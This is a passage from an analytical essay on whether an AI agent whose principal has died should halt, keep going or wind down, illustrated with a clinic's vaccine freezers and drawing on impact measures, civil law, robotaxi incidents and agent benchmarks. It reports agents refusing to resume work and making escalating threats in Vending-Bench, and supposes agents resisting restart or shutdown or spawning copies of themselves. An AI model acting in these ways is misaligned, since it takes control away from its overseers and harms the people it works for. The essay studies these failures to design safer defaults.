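Across the 12 models, the specified-quit prompt raised safety by an average of 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple-quit prompt raised safety by only 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act" that explicit instructions have to overcome. With the specified-quit prompt, safety rose by an average of 0.64 for the six proprietary models but by about 0.15 for the six open-weight ones. The table gives scores for five models, first under the baseline prompt and then under the specified-quit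 prompt.

| Model | Share of tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever quit, although the prompt required it to in certain situations. A default that exists only as an instruction may therefore fail in a weaker model, even if the instruction is simple. GPT-5 scored almost as high on safety as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting far less often, so a model can score high on safety without quitting frequently.

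The scoring also favours quitting. The safety rating covers only the tool calls the agent made, and a run gets the full 3 points if all of them were safe, so an agent that quits before making any risky call gets full marks. One of the simulated tools is an emergency dispatch system, and an agent that quit instead of sending an ambulance would score 3 for safety however ill the patient was. Bonagiri and colleagues report that the models that quit more often improved more on safety, but this scoring would produce some of that pattern by itself.

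Stopping could still have made the agents less helpful, but on average their helpfulness fell very little. Most of the models, however, were not much help to begin with. Under the baseline prompt, all except GPT-5 averaged below 1.2, where a score of 1 means a small chance that the agent accomplished the task. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the agents were largely quitting tasks they would have failed anyway. The clinic's agent has been keeping the vaccine cold, so there is much more to lose if it stops.

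Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a coarse response to ambiguity and that their results come from a single benchmark. They want future agents to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping. Of these, only stopping is possible without a principal. Their workshop paper, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, is about agents with a living user who gets the task back, as the owner of the Bitcoin does. Each scenario also begins with a new request, so an agent that quits probably leaves little running. The experiment gives good reason to stop and ask before an irreversible step, but it did not test whether an agent should stop when nobody will ever answer.

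### A fallback that must be safe

Overman and Bayati make a similar assumption about stopping, but they state it formally. Their method penalises an agent for departing from a fallback, such as doing nothing, and updates the penalty's weight λ after each step:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm that the last action caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer chooses α, the acceptable average rate of harm, and η, which controls how fast λ changes.

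Overman and Bayati prove that average harm will settle at or below α. Under the update rule, λ equals its starting value plus η times the total harm in excess of the target. If λ cannot rise above some limit, the average excess per step must shrink towards zero as the steps accumulate. The fallback limits λ because, once λ is high enough, the agent always chooses the fallback, which causes no harm, and λ then falls by ηα at each step. Overman and Bayati therefore have to assume that ℓ is 0 for the fallback in every state.

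Suppose the clinic used this method with doing nothing as the fallback, α at 0.05 and η at 0.1. Suppose also that λ is already high enough for the agent to do nothing, and that each day with a warm freezer counts as a harm of 1. Each such day raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.05), or 0.095. A higher λ makes the agent favor doing nothing even more strongly, while doing nothing is spoiling the vaccine. So when the fallback is harmful, the correction makes matters worse, and λ never comes down.

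Overman and Bayati list the need for a safe fallback as one of their method's limitations, and neither of their main experiments used inaction as the fallback. In the first, an agent repaired software, sometimes under secret instructions to plant a security flaw. The fallback was a quick repair by an agent without such instructions. Always choosing the fallback would have solved 12% of the problems and let no planted flaws through, while always choosing the most thorough repair would have solved 29% and let a flaw through in 55% of cases. With a 5% target for flaws let through, the method solved 14.3% of the problems and let a flaw through in 5.0% of cases.

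The second experiment used text-based adventure games, which have no option to do nothing. The fallback was whichever action broke the fewest ethical rules, and only violations above that minimum counted as harm, so the fallback scored zero by definition. In a smaller grid-world test, the fallback was to stay put. An action counted as harmful if the agent ended up on a square with any animals, so staying put was harmless only if the agent's square had no animals.

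These experiments support a fallback that someone chose for its safety, which may or may not be inaction. The method also needs someone to report harm. Its guarantee holds when reports are late, as long as the delay is bounded, but an agent that has lost its principal may receive no reports at all.

Under the stepwise baseline, halting scores zero by definition, so that score does not measure outcomes either. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim that it does. They regard avoiding the bad behaviours in their gridworlds as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, and they expect there are other bad behaviours they have not considered.

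A defender of halting can reasonably reply that people can prepare for a halt, even if it does harm. If the clinic knows that the agent will stop when its owner dies, it can arrange for the nurse to check the freezer. Preparing for an agent that improvises is much harder. Predictability is therefore a good reason to announce the default and arrange a backup while the principal is still there, but it helps little if nobody has done so.

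### Halting as an action and shutdown as a goal

A designer who wants an agent to stop could give it the goal of being switched off, but this is riskier than having it take no further action. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) examines a proposal, already explored by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson among others, to make shutdown an advanced AI system's main goal. The usual worry is that a system with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Under this proposal, a system able to escape its confinement would use that ability to shut itself down. A less capable system couldn't reach the switch, so it would work on a secondary goal that people find useful.

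Conitzer warns that an AI system trying to shut itself down might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it had really shut down. It might also delay the shutdown while it made major changes to the world, so that neither the plan nor its backups could fail.

A plain halt gives an agent no reason to prevent its own restart, because it specifies the agent's next action and not a result to secure. Suppose an agent that simply stops has a 5% chance of being restarted, and that a week spent deleting backups and locking people out would reduce the chance to 0.1%. An agent with the goal of staying off has a reason to spend the week that way. On the blockchain that Hu and Fangting imagine, where anyone can revive a frozen agent by adding funds, such an agent would have a reason to make itself impossible to fund. Whoever took over from the lost principal would then be unable to restart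 the agent, a choice that halting is supposed to leave open.

Conitzer suggests making a quick and graceful shutdown, with little influence on the world, part of the system's goal. He also suggests putting a simple, reliable off-switch just outside an inner sandbox that is deliberately weak enough for any dangerous ability to open, so that the system gains little from elaborate preparations. A system whose goal is to press the switch might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to be off might find a destructive way to get there, so he suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the switch.

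These remedies are untested, and Conitzer says they would benefit from a better account of what it means to affect the world as little as possible. A designer who made shutdown the goal to avoid the problems of impact measures would therefore run into them again. Conitzer also warns that training can produce a system that seems to pursue the intended goal but behaves differently outside the conditions in which it was evaluated. By the same reasoning, an agent trained to halt might learn to pursue being off. Software that withdraws the agent's access from outside doesn't depend on the agent having learned the intended goal.

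One of Conitzer's concerns also applies to a plain halt. People might come to depend on a system that has never managed to shut itself down, and then it succeeds. He suggests that they could go back to an earlier, less capable system if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate. The clinic could go back to relying on the nurse, but a halted agent won't alert her, so someone else would have to do so before the vaccine gets warm.

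## The case for continuing

The main argument for continuing is that people rearrange their work around a process that runs reliably, so stopping it disrupts them while letting it run disturbs nobody. On this view, the agent's work is part of the normal course of events, as the clinic assumed when it gave the nurse another job, and halting is the intervention. Researchers on impact measures reached a technical version of this argument by thinking about agents that drive cars. By the early nineteenth century, lawmakers in continental Europe had a practical version for human agents whose principals die.

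### When doing nothing causes a crash

A baseline should describe a course of events in which the agent does no harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction fits this description for a cleaning robot, which can stop in the middle of a room, but not for an agent whose task needs continuous control. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash.

The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the drive because it always branches off from a moving car. The initial inaction baseline, which branches off at the start of the agent's work, may not help either. If a human driver hands over control at speed, the car is already moving at that point, and the baseline is a car that nobody has steered since the handover. This baseline fails in the same way for the clinic's first freezer.

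If the baseline includes a disaster, the agent also isn't penalized for lesser damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have made at least as much mess.

This follows from the rollout formula. Let V be 1 while the seats are clean and 0 once they are ruined, and let γ be 0.9 as before. In a parked car, the baseline sequence is 1, 1, 1 and so on, which averages 1. Spilling coffee reduces the average to 0, so the penalty is 1. On the winding road, suppose the car crashes on the second step in a row without steering. The baseline sequence is then 1, 0, 0 and so on, which averages 0.1, so the penalty for the same spill falls to 0.1. If the agent steers round the bend and spills nothing, the sequence is 1, 1, 0 and so on, because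 in the rollout it stops steering afterwards. That averages 0.19. With absolute differences, the penalty for driving carefully is therefore 0.09, almost as much as for ruining the seats.

A baseline of no-ops from today onwards also fails to penalize carelessness in the clinic example. Suppose the agent keeps the first freezer running but carelessly ruins 10 of the 100 doses. All 100 would spoil under the baseline, so the careless agent has saved 90 doses, and a careful one would have saved 100. Truncated differences give both a score of 0. Absolute differences give the careless agent 90 and the careful one 100, so the careless agent is rated as having the smaller impact.

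Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the driver, such as following the road, but note that this is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe. Writing one can take a lot of time and is not always feasible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. They also object to rollouts that assume the agent never acts again, because an agent that jumps, for example, could not plan its landing. They prefer to predict what the agent would do next under its current policy.

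If following the road is the right baseline for a driver, the agent's usual routine might be the right baseline for the clinic. Measured against that routine, in the same units as before, continuing scores 0 and halting scores 140 in the first week: 100 for the first freezer, 30 for the second and 10 for the missing credit line. These are the stepwise scores with the two defaults exchanged, and continuing now has the lower score because it is the baseline.

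We need a further reason to treat one course as the undisturbed one, and the best candidate is that people rely on it. The clinic rearranged its staff around the daily resets, but as far as we know nobody has arranged anything around next week's credit line. Reliance therefore supports continuing the resets but not the credit line, and the law in several countries makes a similar distinction.

### What the law asks of a person whose principal has died

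In civil-law countries, a mandate is an agreement to handle somebody else's affairs. A French mandate ends when the principal dies (French Business Law, *Article 2003 of the French Civil Code*), but Article 1991 requires the person acting to finish what they had begun by then if there is "péril en la demeure". French Business Law's *Article 1991 of the French Civil Code* translates this as "peril in the house", but the phrase means danger in delay. The wording is the same as in the original code of March 1804 (extract in Criminocorpus, *Le Code civil*, 2023).

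The German Civil Code presumes the opposite. Under section 672, a mandate survives the principal's death in case of doubt. If it does end, and postponing the work would be dangerous, the person acting must carry on until the heir or legal representative "is able to make other arrangements" (in the English translation from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice), and the mandate is treated as still in force to that extent. A German mandate is unpaid, but section 675 applies the same rule to people who manage someone's affairs for payment.

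This provision answers part of the authority argument for halting, because it keeps the old permission in force for urgent work, whether or not the principal had considered the matter before dying. Section 671 also limits a person's freedom to stop while the principal is alive. Someone who gives up a mandate must give the principal a chance to arrange a replacement, unless there is a compelling reason to leave sooner. Anyone who leaves sooner without such a reason must pay for the resulting damage.

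Swiss and Austrian law impose similar duties. The Swiss provision, in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), applies when the end of the mandate would put the principal's interests at risk. The Austrian provision, in JUSLINE's *§ 1022 ABGB*, has been in force since 1812. It gives the person acting for the principal the right and the duty to complete any business they cannot interrupt without evident harm to the heirs.

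French law also covers people who had no mandate, such as a neighbour who starts repairing an absent owner's roof after a storm. *The Law of Contract*, the French Ministry of Justice's English translation of the relevant articles, calls this the management of another's affairs. Nobody has to begin, but under article 1301-1 anyone who does must take reasonable care and continue until the owner or the owner's successor can take over. The corresponding 1804 article, also in Criminocorpus, expressly extended the duty to cases where the owner dies before the business is finished. Because the duty comes from having started and does not require the owner's permission, this would be the closer analogy if an AI agent's authority really did lapse with its principal.

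| Provision | What triggers the duty | What the person must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, article 1991 | Danger in delay | Finish what they had begun | When the task is complete |
| France, article 1301-1 | Having stepped in | Manage the affair with reasonable care | When the owner or a successor can take over |
| Germany, section 672 | Danger in postponement | Carry on with the entrusted work | When the heir or legal representative can make other arrangements |
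| Switzerland, article 405 | Risk to the principal's interests | Carry on with the business | When the principal, heir or representative can conduct it |
| Austria, section 1022 | Evident harm to the heirs from interruption | Complete the business they had begun | When the business is complete |

Under the rules written for a principal's death, danger or likely harm triggers the duty to keep acting, and most of the provisions end that duty once somebody else can act. The German and Swiss wording requires only that the successor be able to take over, so an heir who could look after the freezer but chooses not to still relieves the person who was doing it. The French and Austrian duties to finish a task work well for a sale or a repair, but looking after a freezer is never finished, so the German rule is more useful for the clinic.

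The common law of England and the United States took a stricter view. The principal's death ended the agent's authority at once, even if nobody involved knew of it. Gross's *The Law Of Real Estate Brokers* quotes a court's reason: "There can be no agent where there is no principal." In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, Hartwig used a power of attorney from Weber in a dealing with Bridgman after Weber had died. The court treated the act as void, although Bridgman had not known of the death.

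American lawyers have since softened the rule that an agent's authority can end without the agent's knowledge. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarize the common law, and courts often follow them. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains that the second Restatement of Agency still ended authority without notice, with some exceptions. Under section 3.07 of the third, in OpenCasebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. Some statutes also protect uninformed agents. One in Arizona, Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, covers people acting under a durable power of attorney, which survives the principal's incapacity. What they do in good faith, without actual knowledge of the principal's death, generally binds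 the principal's successors.

American and German law differ most when the agent knows that the principal has died. Section 3.07 makes no exception for urgent work, so a human agent at the clinic would lose the authority to reset the freezer on hearing of the owner's death. Under section 672 of the German code, the same person would probably have a duty to keep resetting it. Other American doctrines may protect someone who keeps the vaccine cold anyway, but section 3.07 does not require anyone to do so.

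These rules were written for people and apply to an AI agent only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), which uses the common law of agency to study such systems, warns that enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. The civil-law duties rely partly on enforcement, since a person who neglects them may have to pay damages. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so a designer who wanted it to behave as section 672 requires would have to build the duty into it.

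### Two cases on the road

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dead lights, including some in the middle of intersections, where other cars had to swerve round them. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopping mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

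Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also ask the company to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the company reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a surge of requests, and a backlog delayed some of the answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of failed lights, which makes it hard to tell how much of the congestion Waymo's own cars caused. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It also planned an update to make them cross such intersections "more decisively".

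One car that waits for confirmation does little harm on a normal day, but many cars waiting at once fill the streets, and Stanford CIS observed that some of the taxis were blocking one another. A default that looks harmless for a single agent can therefore have a large effect if one event triggers it in many agents. Many agents could also lose their principal at the same time, for example if a company that runs thousands of them collapses overnight.

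Continuing to move can also be the worse choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is usually safer than staying stopped in it, but this time the car should have stayed where it was.

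Waymo and Cruise were both still in charge of their fleets, so neither case involved principal loss. Waymo used that control to clear the streets. The cases show only that stopping in place can be more or less dangerous than moving on, depending on what is around the car. An agent with a fixed rule to stop or to move on would have got one of them wrong. The Cruise car's manoeuvre was also closer to a wind-down than to continuing the journey, so it is a warning about any action an agent takes without understanding its situation.

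### Where continuing ends

The main objection to continuing is that, unlike halting, it has no end point. An agent told to carry on as if its principal were alive never has a reason to finish. The clinic's agent might still be resetting the freezer years after the last dose expired, and ordering stock for patients who have long since found another clinic. It would also keep opening credit lines, which would add to its influence.

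Defenders of continuation can reply that, under a rule like section 672, the agent would carry on only with work that is dangerous to postpone. Both freezers qualify because the vaccine spoils within days, even though the 30 doses in the second freezer would have been lost without the agent. Opening another credit line doesn't qualify, because nothing spoils if it waits. The duty to continue also gives the agent no reason to cancel the order or withhold doses from patients.

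With this limit, an agent that resets both freezers and does nothing else scores 60 under the starting-state baseline and 70 under the never-deployed baseline, compared with 190 and 140 for halting. Unlike full continuation, it keeps this advantage, because it opens no new credit lines. Halting still has less impact under the two baselines built on no-ops, scoring 40 against 170 for initial inaction and 0 against 130 for stepwise inaction.

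Necessity is difficult to judge, however. The agent might reason that the clinic will soon be unable to pay for electricity, that the freezers will then fail, and that it must therefore borrow. A person could argue the same way, but heirs and courts can check the person's reasoning afterwards. One remedy is for the principal to list the urgent processes in advance. The agent may then reset the freezers but may not add to the list. Similarly, section 665 of the German code allows a person to depart from a principal's instructions if the principal would presumably approve, but the person must first report the departure and wait for a decision, unless waiting is dangerous.

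If necessity is the only limit, an agent may also continue for too long. The civil-law duty assumes that an heir or representative will turn up, but an AI agent's principal may be a dissolved company or an online group that has drifted apart. The vaccine will be in danger every day until it expires, and a clinic that keeps receiving new stock always has some to protect. A time limit solves this and need not sacrifice much of the benefit of continuing. Suppose there is a 20% chance each day that somebody takes over the freezers. The chance that nobody has done so is 0.8^14, or about 4%, after two weeks and about 0.1% after 30 days. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and an agent that stopped after a month instead of a year would lose very little of it.

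The calculation assumes that somebody may come. If nobody knows that the owner has died or that the agent is looking after the vaccine, the chance of somebody coming on any given day could be close to zero, and a month of resets would only delay the spoilage by a month. The extra time would then help only if the agent used it to tell the nurse.

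## The case for a limited wind-down

The agent can alert the nurse with one message, and if she responds, that protects the vaccine for much longer than a month of resets would. Such a message is a typical step in a wind-down, which deals with what a plain halt would leave unfinished and, unlike continuation, is supposed to end.

Suppose the clinic's agent asks the nurse to look after both freezers, the nurse agrees, and the agent cancels the order and stops. The table totals the scores for this wind-down using the same counts as before, excluding the credit lines that are already open.

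| Default | Starting-state | Initial inaction | Never-deployed | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | 190 | 40 | 140 | 0 |
| Continuing, first week | 70 | 180 | 80 | 140 |
| Winding down | 20 | 130 | 30 | 170 |

Winding down has the lowest score under the starting-state and never-deployed baselines, and its score doesn't grow from week to week. Under the stepwise baseline it has the highest score, because saving the vaccine and cancelling the order both count against it.

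The nurse might also refuse. If p is the chance that she agrees, the expected score for the wind-down under the never-deployed baseline is 30p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 70p. This is lower than the score for continuing if p exceeds about 29%. It is lower than the score for halting even if she is certain to refuse, because the agent has still cancelled the order.

### Plans that can be broken off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, uses the term "abortable plan" for work that an agent can close down cleanly. The online article *low impact*, about agents designed to avoid large side effects, illustrates the idea with an AI that builds self-copying nanomachines to paint a car pink. The machines keep copying themselves after the AI is switched off. If their number doubles every hour, one machine becomes 1,024 after ten hours. If somebody switches the AI off at that point,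 there will still be more than a million machines ten hours later.

Under an abortable plan, the AI gives every machine, including the copies, a quiet self-destruct mechanism that it can trigger at any time. The half-finished job and the abort together then have minimal impact, measured from the start of the plan. Under the stepwise baseline, a halt after ten hours scores zero impact, while the abort scores as a huge intervention because it prevents a million machines from existing.

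Yudkowsky envisioned people deciding when to abort. An agent that has lost its principal would have to start the abort itself, so using his idea as a default in that case goes beyond what he proposed.

Alex Turner, who helped to introduce the stepwise baseline, once proposed a stricter requirement, that an impact measure be "shutdown-safe". Such a measure penalises any plan that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent halfway through. Juggling bombs, for example, would be penalised even if the juggler were skilled enough never to drop one, because the bombs would fall if the juggler were stopped. Turner no longer endorses the list of requirements that included this one. It is still useful for thinking about defaults, because an agent whose plans were all shutdown-safe could just halt, while an agent with abortable plans still has to carry out the abort.

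Whether a halt is harmless therefore depends on how the agent worked before it lost its principal. The clinic's order goes through unless someone cancels it. If the agent had placed an order that lapses unless someone confirms it on the day of payment, halting would have let it lapse. An alarm that rings on the nurse's phone after a missed reset would have similarly protected the vaccine. Neither precaution requires the agent to do anything after the owner's death.

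However, driving and other tasks that need continuous control can't meet Turner's requirement. For other tasks, the requirement mostly affects the order of the steps. People building a nuclear reactor, for example, would install the safety systems before the dangerous parts. An agent that took its steps in the wrong order, or whose designer never considered the matter, will have something to clean up when its principal disappears.

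Leaving the cleanup to people works well for a supervised agent. They can switch it off after a mistake and repair the damage themselves, so the agent never has to judge which of its effects to reverse. Once an agent has lost its principal, this works only if somebody else finds out what the agent has left behind, and the agent may be the only one who can tell them.

### Closing the door and returning the vase

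Most closing actions are a form of offsetting, since they undo effects of the agent's earlier actions. Cancelling the order is an obvious case. Asking the nurse to look after the first freezer again is another, because she stopped when the clinic installed the agent.

Offsetting has a bad reputation among researchers, partly because of agents like the one in the Vase experiment, which rescued a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt to break. *Low impact* gives more alarming examples. An AI that cures cancer could kill enough people to restore the previous death rate, and one that paints cars pink could obscure people's vision so that nobody notices.

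Lindner and colleagues contrast the rescued vase with an example from Krakovna and colleagues in which people want the agent to offset its effects. An agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so it should close the door. As in the red-light example, the agent has no reason to do so under the stepwise baseline, because it already incurred the penalty for the broken vase when it opened the door.

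Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two effects by their purpose. The agent opened the door to get to the shop, and it should undo such effects once it no longer needs them. Keeping the vase unbroken was the reason for the task, so the agent should not undo that effect. Designers rarely put this distinction into the reward. They reward the agent for taking the vase off the belt and do not mention the vase staying whole, because in all but the simplest tasks nobody could list every consequence they want. The agent gets no reward for an unlisted consequence, so the impact penalty gives it a reason to reverse that consequence.

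In the clinic, the 30 rescued doses are clearly part of the purpose, because the owner wanted usable vaccine. Unlike the vase, which stays whole once it is off the belt, the doses spoil if the agent halts, because somebody has to reset the freezer every day. To preserve the purpose of its work, the agent therefore has to take a further action and hand the second freezer to the nurse. The credit lines are clearly a means to that purpose, and the agent can close the unused ones.

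The owner wanted the clinic to have supplies, so the delivery is part of the order's purpose and the payment is only a means to it. The agent cannot cancel one and keep the other. The owner's death may also have changed the purpose, because the clinic has no use for the supplies if it is about to close but may need them badly if a colleague takes it over. The distinction between means and purpose depends on what the agent was doing when it placed the order, and doesn't settle whether anybody still wants the result. If the supplier agrees to postpone the payment for two weeks, the executor can decide. That seems better than cancelling, even though cancelling scores lower on impact under three of the four baselines.

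Some consequences follow from a finished task without quite being its purpose. If an agent paints cars pink, people will notice the colour, and the agent should not try to prevent that. But exempting every consequence of the finished task would allow too much, as *low impact* points out, because the paint might consist of nanomachines that go on copying themselves. The article considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would share, a test that requires no judgement about good and bad. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, but few fill the world with nanomachines.

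By this test, the clinic's agent should leave the 30 doses alone, because any way of keeping the second freezer cold would have saved them. Opening a credit line every week is not typical of running a supply cupboard, so the agent should reverse it. The test fails in other cases. An agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radioactivity as it can, even if a typical shutdown releases more. *Low impact* leaves open whether any test can separate wanted from unwanted consequences without judging what people value.

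### Rewarding work that stays done

As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues propose allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. Suppose the agent measures its impact against initial inaction, and the intact vase brings a penalty of 0.5 at every step. If the agent received a single reward for the rescue, it can now avoid the penalty by putting the vase back. If it instead receives 1 at every step while the vase is safe, it nets 0.5 per step by leaving the vase where it is. An open door brings a penalty and no reward, so the agent still closes it.

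Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that states in which the task is done can have harmful side effects, and a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore those effects. In the clinic, a large reward for cold vaccine might lead the agent to keep borrowing to pay for electricity.

They also object that many tasks have no finished state and provide reward bit by bit. An agent managing a clinic's supplies, for example, never finishes keeping vaccine cold, so it has no completed work to protect while it clears up the rest.

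Their remaining objection, that the agent gains a reason to resist shutdown, is a particular problem for a wind-down, which is supposed to end with the agent shutting down. If the reward depends on the vaccine and still counts once the agent is off, the agent could hand the freezers to the nurse and collect the same reward. But if it estimates that she will remember the daily reset 95% of the time and that it will do the reset itself 99% of the time, it expects to earn more by staying on. An agent that rates its own reliability highly may never find anyone it considers good enough to take over.

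A variant for agents that receive only occasional rewards restarts the baseline each time a reward arrives. Once the agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, the baseline is a world in which the vase is already off the belt, so putting it back would count as a deviation. This protects results that last without further action, but not the 30 doses, because the freezer would still be warm if the agent had done nothing since yesterday's reward. How the variant treats the order also depends on timing. If the last reward came before the agent placed the order, cancelling it returns the clinic to the baseline. If the reward came afterwards, the order is part of the baseline.

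As long as offsetting remains unsolved, an agent can't derive the right closing actions from an impact measure, and somebody has to choose them.

### A business that would not stay closed

There is little direct evidence of how language-model agents close down an activity, and the most instructive case arose by accident. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model began with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email, and used a second agent for physical work such as filling the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

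In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got errors back. It also misread the rules and assumed ten days without sales would count as failure. After searching for a support team that did not exist, it emailed a formal notice that the business was closing.

The model sent its closure notice at message 245, but the $2 charges continued because the notice did not end the contract. Backlund and Petersson describe tools for email, research, stock and prices, but none for giving up the machine. The model treated the charges as theft and reported them to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the simulation automatically prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. The run continued until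 message 1,076.

A plain halt would not have ended the fee either. The model still had $476, enough for another 238 days at $2 a day. But the run also shows how a wind-down can go wrong. The model closed a business that was not failing, took its own announcement as proof that the business had closed, and then spent its effort trying to enforce the closure. It also rejected instructions to resume, which would be a serious fault in an agent whose principal had only been out of reach. Nobody had asked the model to wind anything down, so the comparison with principal loss is an inference.

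In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's, and demanded as much as $30,926.50 over an order that had cost $272.50. An instruction to recover debts before closing could set off the same behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, had the machine stocked and made some sales. It could recover because it had not given anything away.

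These models are now old, and newer ones manage far more complicated businesses, though not reliably. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol started with $1 million and finished its best run with $11.31 million, but went bankrupt around day 190 in its two other runs. Ten of the 90 episodes in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ended in insolvency, including some run by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that can lose track of a business while running it could presumably also lose track of it while closing it.

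*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 20 vending machines to manage for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based program. The final score counts unexpired stock at its purchase price, even in transit, so a model that places a big order on the last day loses nothing. Somebody closing a real business would have to sell that stock, probably at a loss. Like the other two benchmarks, this one measures how well agents run a business, which is weak evidence of how well they could close one.

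The rules of the simulation nevertheless make a good case for winding down. Stock expires 30 or 90 days after it reaches the warehouse, and every expired item sold brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. If machines like these kept selling after their agent halted, the fines would begin within weeks. A visit to empty a machine costs 35 yuan, so clearing all 20 would cost 700 yuan, less than the fine for one expired item. The rent of 4 yuan per machine per day would still be due until somebody ended the leases.

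An agent may have little authority to close the business it runs. In San Francisco, for example, Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop with two human employees. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. If Luna halted, the rent would still fall due and the staff would still have an employer. Luna could end few of these commitments on its own authority, so a wind-down would consist mostly of telling people what it had been doing.

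### Keeping a wind-down short

Besides requiring judgement, a wind-down can drag on. The agent in charge of 20 vending machines might reasonably want to sell the good stock before emptying the shelves, which could keep it operating for up to 90 days. It might then reorder the popular items to keep customers coming until the rest had sold. Although each step would look like part of closing, the agent would in effect be continuing to run the business.

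A fixed list of permitted closing actions removes most of the judgement, and an end date prevents the delay. Leaving aside who should write it, a list for the clinic might read:

1. Tell the nurse and the owner's executor, once each, which freezers need resetting and when the agent will stop.
2. Ask the supplier to postpone the payment.
3. Reset both freezers every day until somebody confirms that they have taken over, or until day 14.
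4. Close any credit line on which the clinic owes nothing.
5. Stop all sub-agents and halt, on day 14 at the latest.

Each item on the list is something to attempt rather than a result to secure, so the agent asks the supplier once and moves on if the supplier refuses. If it were instructed to make sure that the clinic pays nothing, it could keep working indefinitely, as the dispute over the $2 fee shows. The agent should stop on the end date even if some items remain undone, and it is safer if the agent cannot extend that date. Credentials that expire on day 14 would enforce the date without relying on the agent.

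The order of the items allows for the agent being wrong about having lost its principal. Sending a message and postponing a payment do little harm if the owner turns out to be in hospital, but closing a credit line may be hard to reverse. The agent could therefore leave the fourth item until the last day. It should abandon the whole list as soon as anyone with authority tells it to.

The agent has to hand over its work to a person or an organisation. If it started a second agent to reset the freezers and then halted, it would technically have followed the list, but the work would continue unsupervised. Impact measures may not detect this. *Low impact* describes an agent that builds a backup of itself, so that each of the two can count its own impact as almost nothing because the other would do the same work anyway. The simplest protection is to forbid the agent to start new agents or sign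 new contracts once the wind-down has begun.

The agent also has to keep to the list of permitted actions. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the AI manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. An agent that has lost its principal has no one to remind it. Software outside the model could store the list and block any action that isn't on it. If the agent then forgot the list, the worst result would be an unfinished wind-down.

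A fixed list cannot cover what its writer did not foresee. If the clinic's list predated the second freezer, the agent would tell the nurse about the first freezer but stop resetting the second, and the 30 doses would spoil as they would after a plain halt.

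## Is harm that follows a halt the agent's doing?

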